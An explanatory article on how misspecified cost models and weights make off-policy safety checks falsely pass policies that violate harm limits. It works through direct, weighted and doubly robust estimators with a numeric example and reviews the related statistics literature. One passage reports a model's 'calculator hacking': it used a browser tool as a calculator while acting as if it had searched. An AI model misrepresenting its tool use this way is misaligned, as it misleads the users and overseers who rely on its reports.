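# How misspecified cost models make violated safety constraints look satisfied

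## Checking a safety limit from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. Researchers call such a rule a policy, and it assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. A policy may choose which article heads a news page or which drug a patient receives. A language model is also a policy, and its actions are its replies. Much of the literature is about estimating a policy's reward, which is whatever its operator wants more of. Safety researchers add a cost, a non-negative number that records the harm in one decision or episode. Operators compare the expected cost with a limit before they let a new policy run.

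### The constrained problem

An operator could simply subtract harm from reward and maximise the difference, but then a large enough gain would buy any amount of harm. Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies from feedback while holding harm down, usually keeps the two quantities apart:

maximise the expected reward of π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the new policy, C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the limit, the largest expected cost that satisfies the safety constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) pose the problem this way for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness, then require the average predicted cost of the replies to stay below a threshold.

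The limit applies to average cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process that must stay under a maximum temperature. A limit on expected cost bounds only the mean over many episodes, so it does not forbid overheating in any single episode. If every harmful event has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy can cause harm in one of every hundred decisions indefinitely and still comply.

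The operator could measure C(π) by running the new policy and counting the harms, but by then they have already happened. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a trial run may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. Companies also have commercial reasons to check a policy on logged data first. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a content platform that screens candidate recommendation systems on historical data before any live test.

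### What the log contains

The logging policy, μ, is the policy that was running when the data were collected. (Many papers call μ the behaviour policy and π the target or evaluation policy.) For each decision i, the log contains the situation xᵢ, the action aᵢ that the logging policy took, and the cost cᵢ that followed. Ideally it also contains μ(aᵢ|xᵢ), the probability that the logging policy would choose that action in that situation. If it doesn't, the operator has to estimate this probability. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write that a perfect estimate is rare in complex systems such as web search.

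The contextual bandit is the one-step case, in which each decision is independent of the others and its cost follows immediately. Sequences of decisions cause further problems, but the basic error already appears with one step.

The log doesn't include the cost of actions that the logging policy did not take. A hospital that gave a patient one drug never learns how the same patient would have fared on another. Language models are a partial exception, because an evaluator can give an old prompt to a new model and read the reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI cut logged conversations off at a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model as a grader to label misbehaviour. Even then, the recorded cost omits any harm that the grader misses.

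### A worked example

Suppose a decision has cost 1 if a harmful event follows and 0 otherwise, so that expected cost is the probability of harm, and suppose the limit d is 0.01. One available action is risky. The logging policy hardly ever takes it, but the new policy takes it in a tenth of its decisions, perhaps because the action earns more reward.

| | Risky action | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
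| Probability under the logging policy, μ | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Probability under the new policy, π | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| True expected cost, c | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Cost that the model predicts, ĉ | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Importance weight, w = π/μ | 100 | about 0.90 |

The true cost of the new policy is

C(π) = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0018 + 0.0200 = 0.0218

which is over twice the limit. The risky action makes up a tenth of the decisions and causes more than nine tenths of the harm. The logging policy's own cost is about 0.0022, comfortably within the limit, so nothing in the operator's safety record so far would raise an alarm.

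A limit of one in a hundred is not unusually strict. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) list industrial processes and energy systems among the applications that need small limits, and say the small-limit problem is severely under-studied. When the limit is smaller, a smaller absolute error can move an estimate from one side of it to the other.

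### The direct estimate

The most obvious way to fill the gaps in the log is to learn a cost model ĉ(x,a), a function that predicts the expected cost of an action in a situation, and then to ask what it predicts for the new policy:

Direct estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) ĉ(xᵢ,a)

For each of the n logged situations, the inner sum averages the model's predictions over the available actions, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. The outer sum averages the results over situations. The recorded costs affect the estimate only because the model is fitted to them.

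This estimate is right on average if the cost model's errors average to zero over the situations the new policy faces and the actions it takes in them. A misspecified model, one whose form or inputs prevent it from matching the true costs however much data it gets, is not guaranteed to meet this condition. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit the model without reference to the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that don't matter for the estimate. Jiang and Li add that the resulting bias is hard to quantify from the data.

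In the example the direct estimate is

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0018 + 0.0010 = 0.0028

or less than a third of the limit. The new policy appears to pass with room to spare. This is a false pass: an estimate (or a bound) at or below the limit for a policy whose true cost is above it.

A smaller error would also have produced a false pass. The risky action's true cost is 0.20, but any prediction below 0.082 would have been low enough. Comparing the model's average prediction with the true average under the logging policy would not have caught the mistake. The model predicts about 0.0020 and the true value is 0.0022, a shortfall of roughly 9 percent that most analysts would accept. The error on the risky action is 0.19 under both policies, but it is multiplied by 0.001 in the logging policy's average and by 0.10 in the new policy's.

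### Why an error on the low side does more harm

An estimate that is too high can also lead the operator to reject an acceptable policy, keep the old one and forgo some reward. A false pass harms the people affected by the policy. In the example, the policy causes about 21,800 harmful events per million decisions, while the limit allows 10,000 and the direct estimate was 2,800.

Chittepu and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method. If a trained language model fails a final test on held-out data, their algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which they define as a safe outcome, and the practitioner may go back to an earlier model. This is reasonable when the fallback is safe, but less reasonable in a field like medicine, where the existing treatment policy may be doing harm that the rejected one would have prevented. The case for treating low errors as worse therefore depends on having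 a tolerable policy to fall back on, as there is in the example.

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) observe in *COptiDICE* that errors in estimated reward may be tolerable as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, whereas a cost constraint depends on the estimated value itself. For example, a reward model that halves every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but a cost model that halves every cost makes any policy with a true cost between the limit d and 2d appear to satisfy the constraint.

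Training can then make the problem worse. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain that when the estimated cost is too low, a learning algorithm treats high-reward actions that violate the constraint as safe and selects them. An overestimated cost tends to steer the algorithm away from such actions, but also from some good policies.

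Estimates are sometimes far too low in practice. Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what they call "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have met it according to the forecast but violated it after release. This was their largest error for that model, and most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments, so it is evidence that low estimates are dangerous in general, not evidence about misspecified cost models.

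### The weighted estimate and overlap

An analyst who distrusts the cost model can do without one, and use the recorded costs directly after correcting for how often each action appears:

Weighted estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ,aᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x,a) = π(a|x) / μ(a|x)

The importance weight w is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. The risky action makes up one in a thousand logged decisions and would make up one in ten under the new policy, so each logged instance gets a weight of 100. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring. With the right weights, the risky action contributes 0.001 × 100 × 0.20 = 0.0200 on average and the other actions contribute 0.0018. The total is 0.0218, which equals the true cost.

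The weighted estimate needs accurate logging probabilities and overlap, the degree to which the logged data contain the actions that the new policy would take. At minimum, the logging policy must give a positive probability to every action that the new policy might take. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, note that this condition fails when the logging policy always makes the same choice in a given situation and the new policy might make another, or when the new policy has actions that did not exist before. They give the resulting error as the expected outcome of the missing actions multiplied by the new policy's probability of taking them.

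In effect, the estimator sets the outcome of every missing action to zero. This error is pessimistic for a non-negative reward but optimistic for a cost, because it makes untried actions look harmless. If the logging policy in the example had never taken the risky action, the weighted estimate would have averaged 0.0018, even lower than the direct estimate. More data from that policy would not help. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that when overlap fails, the data contain no information about outcomes in the unsupported region.

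Overlap can meet the minimum condition and still be too small to give a useful estimate. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 possible recommendations and a new policy that spread its choices evenly over the ten best. When the logging policy chose uniformly among all 10,000, a log of 1,000 decisions included one of those ten items only once on average. Each of the ten had a weight of 1,000, so a single success moved the estimate by a full unit, and the estimates clustered at zero and one. Logging that concentrated on promising items gave the same accuracy with 1,000 records as uniform logging gave with 100,000. They were estimating a reward, the chance that a user accepts a recommendation, but in a safety check an estimate of zero would pass any limit.

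### The doubly robust estimate

The doubly robust estimate starts from the cost model's answer and uses the log to correct it:

Doubly robust estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) ĉ(xᵢ,a) + w(xᵢ,aᵢ) (cᵢ − ĉ(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

The inner sum is the direct estimate. The rest is a weighted average of residuals, where a residual is the logged cost minus the predicted cost. In the example, the residual on the risky action averages 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The action appears in the log with probability 0.001 and has a weight of 100, so the correction averages 0.001 × 100 × 0.19 = 0.019. The residuals on the other actions average zero. Adding 0.019 to the direct estimate of 0.0028 gives exactly the true cost, 0.0218, even though the model underestimates the risky action's cost by a factor of twenty.

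The estimate is also right on average when the cost model is right but the weights are badly wrong, because the residuals then average zero for every action, and weighting them still gives an average of zero. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the cost model or the weights to be right, and the analyst doesn't have to know which. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought the technique, already established in statistics, to contextual bandits in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*.

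They tested it on nine public classification datasets, treating a classifier as the new policy and estimating its error rate. For each test item, they revealed the loss for one label chosen at random. They then computed all three estimates and compared them with the error rate on the complete data, repeating this 500 times. Their linear loss model fitted poorly, and the direct estimate was badly biased. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust one varied less from run to run because residuals tend to be smaller than the raw losses. The test was favourable because they knew the logging probabilities exactly and no label had a probability below 1 in 26, whereas the risky action in the example has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

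Jiang and Li stress that, for the guarantee to hold, neither the cost model nor the new policy should depend on the records that go into the formula. In practice, this means splitting the log and fitting on one part only. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the logs that the logging policy might have produced, and the estimate from an operator's single log can fall well below that average.

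A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if either the weights or the cost model is right. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025) argue in *Rescuing double robustness* that analysts in applied work should expect both to be wrong to some degree. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the remaining error depends on the product of the cost model's error and the error in the weights.

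## How the combined estimate fails when both of its parts are wrong

A few lines of algebra yield an exact expression for the product of the two errors, and this expression gives both the size and the sign of the average error. For a safety limit, the sign determines whether the error makes a false pass or a needless rejection more likely.

### Deriving the average error

Let w̄ be the weight the analyst uses. It differs from the true weight w if the analyst capped it (truncation) or misjudged the logging probability. E_μ[…] averages over situations and the actions the logging policy takes in them, and E_π[…] is the same average with the new policy choosing the actions. As before, the derivation assumes minimum overlap and a split log. It also assumes that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and its cost.

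Since μ times w equals π, the true weight turns an average under the logging policy into an average under the new one. For any quantity f(x,a),

E_π[f] = E_μ[w f]

The true cost of the new policy is therefore

C(π) = E_μ[w c]

The direct estimate, which is the first part of the doubly robust estimate, averages to

E_π[ĉ] = E_μ[w ĉ]

The second part is the correction, which multiplies each residual by w̄. For a given situation and action the logged cost averages c(x,a), so the correction averages to

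E_μ[w̄ (c − ĉ)]

Adding the two parts and subtracting the true cost leaves

average error = E_μ[w ĉ] + E_μ[w̄ (c − ĉ)] − E_μ[w c]

= E_μ[w̄ (c − ĉ)] − E_μ[w (c − ĉ)]

= E_μ[(w̄ − w)(c − ĉ)]

The first factor is the error in the weight, and the second is the amount by which the model underpredicts. If either factor is zero for every situation and action, the product is always zero and the estimate is right on average. This property is called double robustness. The products can also average to zero because positive and negative ones cancel, but an analyst cannot count on that.

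The same error can be written as an average under the new policy:

average error = −E_π[(1 − w̄/w)(c − ĉ)]

The correction leaves a share 1 − w̄/w of the model's error in place. If the weight used is 10 and the true weight is 100, 90 percent of the error remains. If the logging policy never takes some action, the log has no residuals for that action, and all of the model's error for it remains.

Dudík and colleagues (2011) give the same result in different notation. They write Δ for the model's prediction minus the truth, and δ for 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true logging probability and p̂ is the analyst's estimate of it. Their Theorem 1 gives the size of the average error as |E[Δδ]|. The average is over situations only, because they consider a new policy that always picks the same action in a given situation. A weight computed from p̂ is p/p̂ times the true weight, so δ is the uncorrected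 share 1 − w̄/w. The theorem also covers truncation, because capping a weight of 100 at 10 has the same effect as overestimating the logging probability tenfold.

Theorem 1 covers only the absolute value, but the signed version, which a safety check needs, appears one step earlier in the proof.

### The sign of the error

For each situation and action, the contribution to the error depends on which way the two parts are wrong:

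| | Model too low (ĉ < c) | Model too high (ĉ > c) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight too small (w̄ < w) | Pulls the estimate below the truth | Pushes the estimate above the truth |
| Weight too large (w̄ > w) | Pushes the estimate above the truth | Pulls the estimate below the truth |

If the cost model's predictions are too low, the residuals are positive on average and the correction raises the estimate, but not far enough if the weights are too small. This is the main danger for a safety check, because an analyst may well have a cost model that underpredicts harm on unfamiliar actions (the next section explains why) and may cap the large weights on those same actions to reduce noise.

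The opposite pair of mistakes is also dangerous, though less obviously. Suppose the model in the running example pessimistically predicts a cost of 0.40 for the risky action, twice the truth, and the analyst uses a weight of 200 where 100 is correct. The direct estimate is 0.0018 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.0418. The correction averages 0.001 × 200 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.0400, so the doubly robust estimate averages 0.0018, lower than any estimate so far from the optimistic model. With a weight of 300, the average would be negative, which is impossible for a cost but would satisfy any limit. A pessimistic cost model therefore makes the direct estimate safer but doesn't necessarily do the same for the doubly robust estimate.

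### When the error produces a false pass

For a policy whose true cost is above the limit, the estimate is at or below d on average when

E_μ[(w − w̄)(c − ĉ)] ≥ C(π) − d

A violated constraint looks satisfied only if the estimate is too low by at least the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, which in the example is 0.0218 − 0.0100 = 0.0118.

Only the risky action contributes to the correction, which averages 0.001 × w̄ × 0.19, so the result depends on the weight that the analyst gives to that one action:

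| Weight used on the risky action | Average correction | Doubly robust estimate | Result against the limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 0.0190 | 0.0218 | Violation detected |
| 50 | 0.0095 | 0.0123 | Violation detected |
| 30 | 0.0057 | 0.0085 | False pass |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0047 | False pass |
| 0 (direct estimate) | 0 | 0.0028 | False pass |

With a weight of 10, the average error is 0.001 × (10 − 100) × 0.19 = −0.0171 and the estimate is 0.0047, less than half the limit. The estimate crosses the limit at a weight of about 38. An analyst could therefore halve the correct weight and still detect this violation, so a flawed correction can still be useful.

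A fairly careful analyst could still arrive at a weight of 10, either by capping all weights at 10 or by estimating the logging probability of the risky action as 0.01 when it is 0.001. The second error is only 0.009, but because the weight divides by that probability, it makes the weight ten times too small.

Less extreme errors can also combine to give a false pass. If the model predicts a cost of 0.05 for the risky action and the analyst uses a weight of 20, the estimate is 0.0018 + 0.0050 + 0.001 × 20 × 0.15 = 0.0098, just under the limit. If either the predicted cost or the weight had been correct, the estimate would have been 0.0218.

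### Why small average errors are not enough

A doubly robust estimate can be far off even when the model and the weights are each only moderately wrong on average, if both errors are concentrated on the same few decisions. The estimate's error depends on the average product of the two errors, which can be much larger than the product of their averages. Doubly robust estimates have a reputation for tolerating moderate errors because, when both errors are spread evenly, a model and weights that are each off by a tenth give an estimate that is off by about a hundredth.

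In the example with a weight of 10, the model's average error under the logging policy is 0.001 × 0.19 = 0.00019. The true weights average 1 and the analyst's average 0.91, a shortfall of 0.09. Multiplying the model's average error by this shortfall gives 0.0000171, which would be negligible. The actual error is 0.0171, a thousand times larger, because both mistakes occur on the same 0.1% of decisions.

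A smaller limit makes these averages even less informative. Suppose the limit is 0.0001, the new policy takes a risky action in one decision per thousand, and the logging policy takes it in one per hundred thousand. The action again has a true cost of 0.20 and a predicted cost of 0.01, and all other actions are harmless. The true cost of the policy is 0.0002, twice the limit. With a weight of 10 instead of 100, the doubly robust estimate averages

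0.001 × 0.01 + 0.00001 × 10 × 0.19 = 0.000029

which is less than a third of the limit. Yet the model's average error on logged actions is now only 0.0000019, and the analyst's weights average 0.9991. Both figures are a hundred times better than before, and the estimate is still too low by a factor of seven.

A policy at twice its limit d exceeds it by exactly d, so the error that the check can tolerate shrinks in proportion to the limit. The actual error need not shrink with it. An assurance that an estimate is accurate to within 0.001 on average is useful when the limit is 0.01 but useless when the limit is 0.0001. The relevant error is the model's error on the actions that the new policy favours, multiplied by the share that the weights fail to correct.

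### Two plausible models that fail together

The best-known evidence that the combined estimate can be badly wrong when both of its parts are wrong comes from statistics. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) studied how to estimate a population average when about half of the values are missing. The problem has the same structure as checking a new policy. An observed value corresponds to a decision where the logging policy took the action the new policy would take, and its weight is one divided by the probability of observing it.

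Each simulated person had four independent normal variables. The outcome was a linear function of these variables plus a little noise, with a true mean of 210, and the chance of observing it was a logistic function of the same variables. People with observed outcomes averaged 200 and the rest averaged 220, so an analyst had to adjust for the difference.

The simulated analyst saw only four nonlinear transformations of the four variables, and used them to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability of observation. Both models had the wrong form, but neither looked wrong. In a typical sample, the outcome model explained 81 percent of the variance among observed cases, and its residuals showed little sign of a problem. Each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct version.

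Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 200 people and another 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, and applied several estimators to each sample. The results below are for the case where both models were wrong. Bias is the average estimate minus 210, and the typical error is the root mean squared error, which reflects both bias and scatter.

| Method | Bias, n = 200 | Typical error, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | Typical error, n = 1,000 |
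|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Weighting alone | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| Standard doubly robust formula | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |
| Doubly robust, regression fitted with weights | −2.20 | 3.83 | −2.99 | 3.33 |
| Doubly robust, grouped observation probabilities added to the regression | −1.27 | 3.51 | −1.49 | 2.10 |

When both models were wrong, no doubly robust method beat plain regression. The standard formula, the one in the derivation above, averaged about 189 in the larger samples, against a true value of 210. It had almost no bias when either model was correct. A variant that added the inverse of the estimated probability to the regression as an input had a bias of −7,527 in the larger samples.

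More data made the standard formula worse. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, a reply published alongside the paper, traced this to a few records. They repeated the simulation and found one sample in which a person's true weight was 38.7 but the wrong logistic model gave 17,068. The doubly robust estimate from that sample was −2,213. In the notation of Dudík and colleagues, δ for that person is about −440, so the estimate includes the outcome model's error multiplied by about 440 with its sign reversed.

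This also makes the figure of −21.03 imprecise. Robins and colleagues got −13.91 from the same design, and they warn that 1,000 repetitions are too few to estimate the average of such a lopsided distribution precisely. But extreme samples don't fully explain the finding. At the larger sample size, the median absolute error, which doesn't depend on how bad the worst samples are, was 5.32 for the standard formula and 1.15 for regression.

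### The dispute over the simulation

Kang and Schafer had quoted a 2005 paper by Bang and Robins that recommended doubly robust estimates for routine use, and Robins was among those who replied to them. The replies were mainly about whether plain regression had done better because it was the better method.

Robins and colleagues attributed regression's success to luck or "cherry-picking". To show this, they kept the same population but swapped the observed and missing cases. With both models wrong, regression had a bias of 4.97 at both sample sizes, and every doubly robust method did better. At the larger sample size, the standard formula had a bias of 3.07 and a mean squared error of 11.53, compared with 26.62 for regression. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, made the similar but gentler point that one could equally well build a scenario in which regression fails.

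Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied cherry-picking. They said they had fixed the main features of the example in advance, to resemble a real study of dieting among adolescent girls, and had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They explained that regression did so well because their linear model predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors nearly cancelled among the missing cases. When Robins and colleagues swapped the missing and observed cases, the model predicted too high throughout, so the errors no longer cancelled.

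On this evidence, both sides are right about what matters for a safety check. Regression did well because its errors offset each other, and the analyst could not have known in advance that they would. The errors in the running example do not offset each other, because they all fall on one action and in the same direction.

A second disagreement was about whether an analyst could notice the problem. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, argues that the usual checks cannot detect an error in the outcome model where observations are very scarce, because the model is extrapolating there. Large weights at least show the analyst that the estimate is uncertain, but a regression gives no such warning when it extrapolates. He changed one of the four visible variables so that the linear model explained about 99 percent of the variance among observed cases but was badly off for the missing ones.

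Kang and Schafer replied that a simple plot would have exposed this. They plotted the residuals against the estimated probability of observation, saw a clear bend at low probabilities, and added flexible terms to the regression to fit it. The bias fell to 0.30 at the larger sample size. Their remedy works if the log contains enough low-probability cases to fit a curve. In the running example, a log of 1,000 decisions contains about one instance of the risky action, and four times out of five that instance causes no harm. One instance is too few to reveal a bend, so Tan's argument is stronger for rare costs.

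Better weights can help considerably. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, blamed the logistic regression and replaced it with a boosted model that used the same misleading variables. A boosted model combines many small step functions and tends not to produce spurious probabilities near zero. With logistic weights, the standard doubly robust formula had 51.3 times the typical error of regression, and with boosted weights it had 0.9 times. When they added an interaction to the true outcome but left it out of the regression, the ratio with boosted weights fell to 0.6. Kang and Schafer objected that this gave the analyst a flexible model for the weights but no chance to improve the outcome model. Adding the missing interaction, which was easy to find in the data, made regression about as accurate as the best doubly robust methods.

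The hybrid estimator that Tsiatis and Davidian suggested in the exchange would be hazardous for a safety check. It uses the outcome model alone wherever the probability of observation is very small, and the doubly robust formula elsewhere. This avoids enormous weights, and Kang and Schafer liked the idea. But in the running example, any cutoff above 0.001 would remove the correction from the risky action and return the estimate to 0.0028. The hybrid uses the model alone where the log can't be used to test it, which is reasonable only if there is another reason to believe the model there.

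Robins and colleagues argued that when weights vary this much, no single estimate is adequate, whether it comes from regression or a doubly robust formula, and that analysts usually can't tell from the data which one to believe. They said the analyst should either decline to estimate the average or report how the answer changes across many pairs of models. Kang and Schafer wrote that no method should be applied "routinely or uncritically".

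### When two wrong models beat one

Simulations can show that two wrong models are sometimes worse than one, but they can't show when. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, studied the question algebraically for treatment effects in large samples. Their bias formula has the same product form as the one derived above. They compare using two wrong models with using only a wrong model for the weights and no outcome model.

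In the notation of the safety problem, the weighted estimate has an average error of

A = E_μ[(w̄ − w) c]

which is the doubly robust error with ĉ set to zero. Adding a cost model subtracts

B = E_μ[(w̄ − w) ĉ]

and the doubly robust error is A − B. Waernbaum and Pazzagli prove that the doubly robust error can be smaller in size than A only if B is less than twice the size of A. If A and B also have the same sign, this is enough to guarantee it. The outcome model may be quite wrong, then, provided that it moves the estimate in the right direction and by less than twice the distance needed.

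Analysts often stabilise the weighted estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the condition stricter. The remaining error then depends on how strongly the mistakes in the weights correlate with the outcome. If that correlation is near zero, the weighted estimate is already good, and only an accurate outcome model will improve it.

They illustrate this with an example in which the true treatment effect is 5.94 and both models have the wrong form. The bias was −0.16 for simple weighting, 0.05 for normalised weighting and −0.02 for the doubly robust estimate. In three further designs, the doubly robust estimate had the smallest large-sample bias in two and normalised weighting in the third. They conclude that adding an outcome model will often reduce the bias but that there is "no guarantee". All their examples had reasonable overlap, so none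 had the extreme weights that caused the problems in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

A cost model can meet the condition easily and still leave a false pass. In the running example with a weight of 10, A is 0.001 × (−90) × 0.20 = −0.0180 and B is 0.001 × (−90) × 0.01 = −0.0009. They have the same sign and B is far smaller than twice A, so the doubly robust estimate must be closer to the true cost than the weighted estimate is. Any prediction for the risky action between 0 and 0.40 would have met the condition. The doubly robust estimate is 0.0047 and the weighted estimate is 0.0038, so both are below the limit, while the true cost of 0.0218 is above it.

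The uncorrected share, 1 − w̄/w, determines whether the combined estimate improves on the cost model alone. Doubly robust methods did poorly in this comparison in 2007. Suppose the model errs in the same direction everywhere. If every weight is between zero and twice its true value, the uncorrected share is always between −1 and 1, so the correction reduces the average error. Capping correct weights meets this condition, so a capped correction never increases an underpredicting model's average error. Weights that are far too large can make the error much worse, as happened with the person whose weight was 17,068.

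### How overlap changes the size of the failure

Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, varied the overlap directly. They simulated a treatment that raises everyone's outcome by 1, with 10,000 datasets for each scenario and 500 people per dataset in the main results. Six background variables influenced both the outcome and the chance of treatment. To make both models wrong, they fitted both with the square of one variable instead of the variable itself.

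When overlap was good, everyone had between a 5 and a 95 percent chance of treatment. When it was poor, 36 percent of people were outside that range. About 40 percent of people received the treatment in both cases. The table gives the bias with both models wrong, or with the single model wrong where a method uses only one:

| Method | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, no trimming | −0.33 | −0.98 |
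| Doubly robust, with trimming | −0.33 | −0.84 |
| Outcome regression alone | −0.37 | −1.08 |
| Weighting alone, no trimming | −0.30 | −1.06 |

With the same modelling mistake, the doubly robust estimate averaged about two thirds of the true effect when overlap was good, but almost none of it when overlap was poor (0.02, when the true effect was 1). Unlike in Kang and Schafer's simulation, the doubly robust estimate was slightly less biased than regression, but it would have been no more useful for judging whether the treatment worked.

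Trimming means restricting the analysis to people whose estimated chance of treatment is between 5 and 95 percent. Truncation instead keeps every record and caps its weight. Trimming helped greatly when only the outcome model was wrong. Under poor overlap, it cut the typical error from 2.11 to 0.19, mostly by removing noise. When both models were wrong, it removed only about a seventh of the bias. It did even less when the analyst left out two variables, changing the bias under poor overlap from −1.00 to −0.98.

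Yang and colleagues recommend that analysts with poor overlap study a narrower population in which overlap is adequate. This is sensible for a medical question, since a doctor can use an answer that applies only to patients who might plausibly receive either treatment. The equivalent in a safety check would be to leave out decisions where the new policy does something the logging policy rarely did. But the operator intends to deploy the policy on those decisions too, and in the running example they cause more than nine tenths of the harm, so an estimate that left them out would describe a different and safer policy.

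They also compared methods on 1,060 real patients who had one of two operations for uterine fibroids. The estimated difference in quality of life was 4.93 points with the doubly robust method, 3.73 after they excluded patients whose estimated chance of having one of the operations was below 10 or above 90 percent, and 3.84 with regression alone. Nobody knows the true value, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. Still, the choice of method would have determined any decision that depended on whether the estimated difference exceeded 4 points.

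All of these studies estimate population averages or treatment effects, so they are evidence of how large the failure can be, but not of its direction for safety costs. Most of the biases are negative when both models are wrong, but this results from the studies' designs. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, people with lower outcomes were more likely to receive the treatment, which makes a badly adjusted estimate too low. In Kang and Schafer's population, the standard doubly robust estimate was far too low in the original version and too high after Robins and colleagues swapped the observed and missing cases.

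## Why learned cost models underpredict rare, costly events

A cost model can err in either direction, but one trained on safety logs tends to underpredict because the logs contain little harm and few examples of the most dangerous actions. Some of the resulting errors shrink as the log grows, but those caused by misspecification do not. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in a log of limited size, and either can make a violated constraint look satisfied.

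### Few recorded harms

A standard way to predict the probability p of a harmful event is logistic regression, which models the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argue that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of records. Their main application was war, which occurred in only 1,042 (0.34 percent) of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries.

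The many uneventful records cover safe circumstances in detail. The few recorded events cover only some dangerous circumstances and tend to miss those that most resemble safe ones. The fitted boundary between the two groups therefore lies too far toward the events, so the model treats some dangerous circumstances as safe.

For a model with one input whose effect is already known, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the estimated constant as

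bias ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

where n is the number of records and p̄ is the average probability of an event. When events are rare, this is roughly −1 divided by twice the expected number of events. In the running example the logging policy causes harm in 0.0022 of its decisions, so a log of 1,000 decisions gives

(0.0022 − 0.5) / (1,000 × 0.0022 × 0.9978) ≈ −0.23

A shift of −0.23 in the log-odds makes the odds of harm about 20 percent too low. The shortfall is about 2 percent with 10,000 decisions and about 0.2 percent with 100,000.

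Analysts usually also underpredict rare events by treating the fitted coefficients as exact. King and Zeng correct for this by adding (0.5 − p) p (1 − p) V to each predicted probability p, where V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. If the model predicts 0.01 for the risky action and V is 1, the correction is 0.49 × 0.0099 × 1 ≈ 0.005, which raises the prediction by half. V is largest for unusual inputs. In simulated datasets of 20,000 records with an event rate of 0.15 percent, the corrected and ordinary probabilities differed by as much as 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice the limit in the example.

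Neither effect alone is large enough to explain the error in the example. Predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.20 is an error of 3.2 in log-odds, about fourteen times the bias calculated for a log of 1,000 entries. Even with the corrected prediction of 0.015, the direct estimate would be only 0.0033.

The direction of the bias is also less certain than King and Zeng's summary suggests. As they acknowledge, the average prediction of an ordinary logistic regression exactly equals the event rate in its training data, so if some predictions are too low, others must be too high. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2017), Puhr, Heinze and colleagues simulated 45 scenarios with event rates from 1 to 10 percent. Ordinary logistic regression had no bias on average, but its predictions tended to be too low for low-risk cases and too high for high-risk ones, which is the opposite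 of the pattern that leads to a false pass.

The same simulations show that corrections for rare events can overshoot. Firth's penalty, a popular remedy for small samples, overpredicted the overall event rate by up to 19.4 percent, and King and Zeng's preferred correction overpredicted it by up to 38.8 percent. With a single yes-or-no input, Firth's penalty is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, one group has 5 events among 100 people and the other has 1 event among 5 people. The ordinary estimates of the event rates are 5 and 20 percent, and Firth's are 5.44 and 25 percent.

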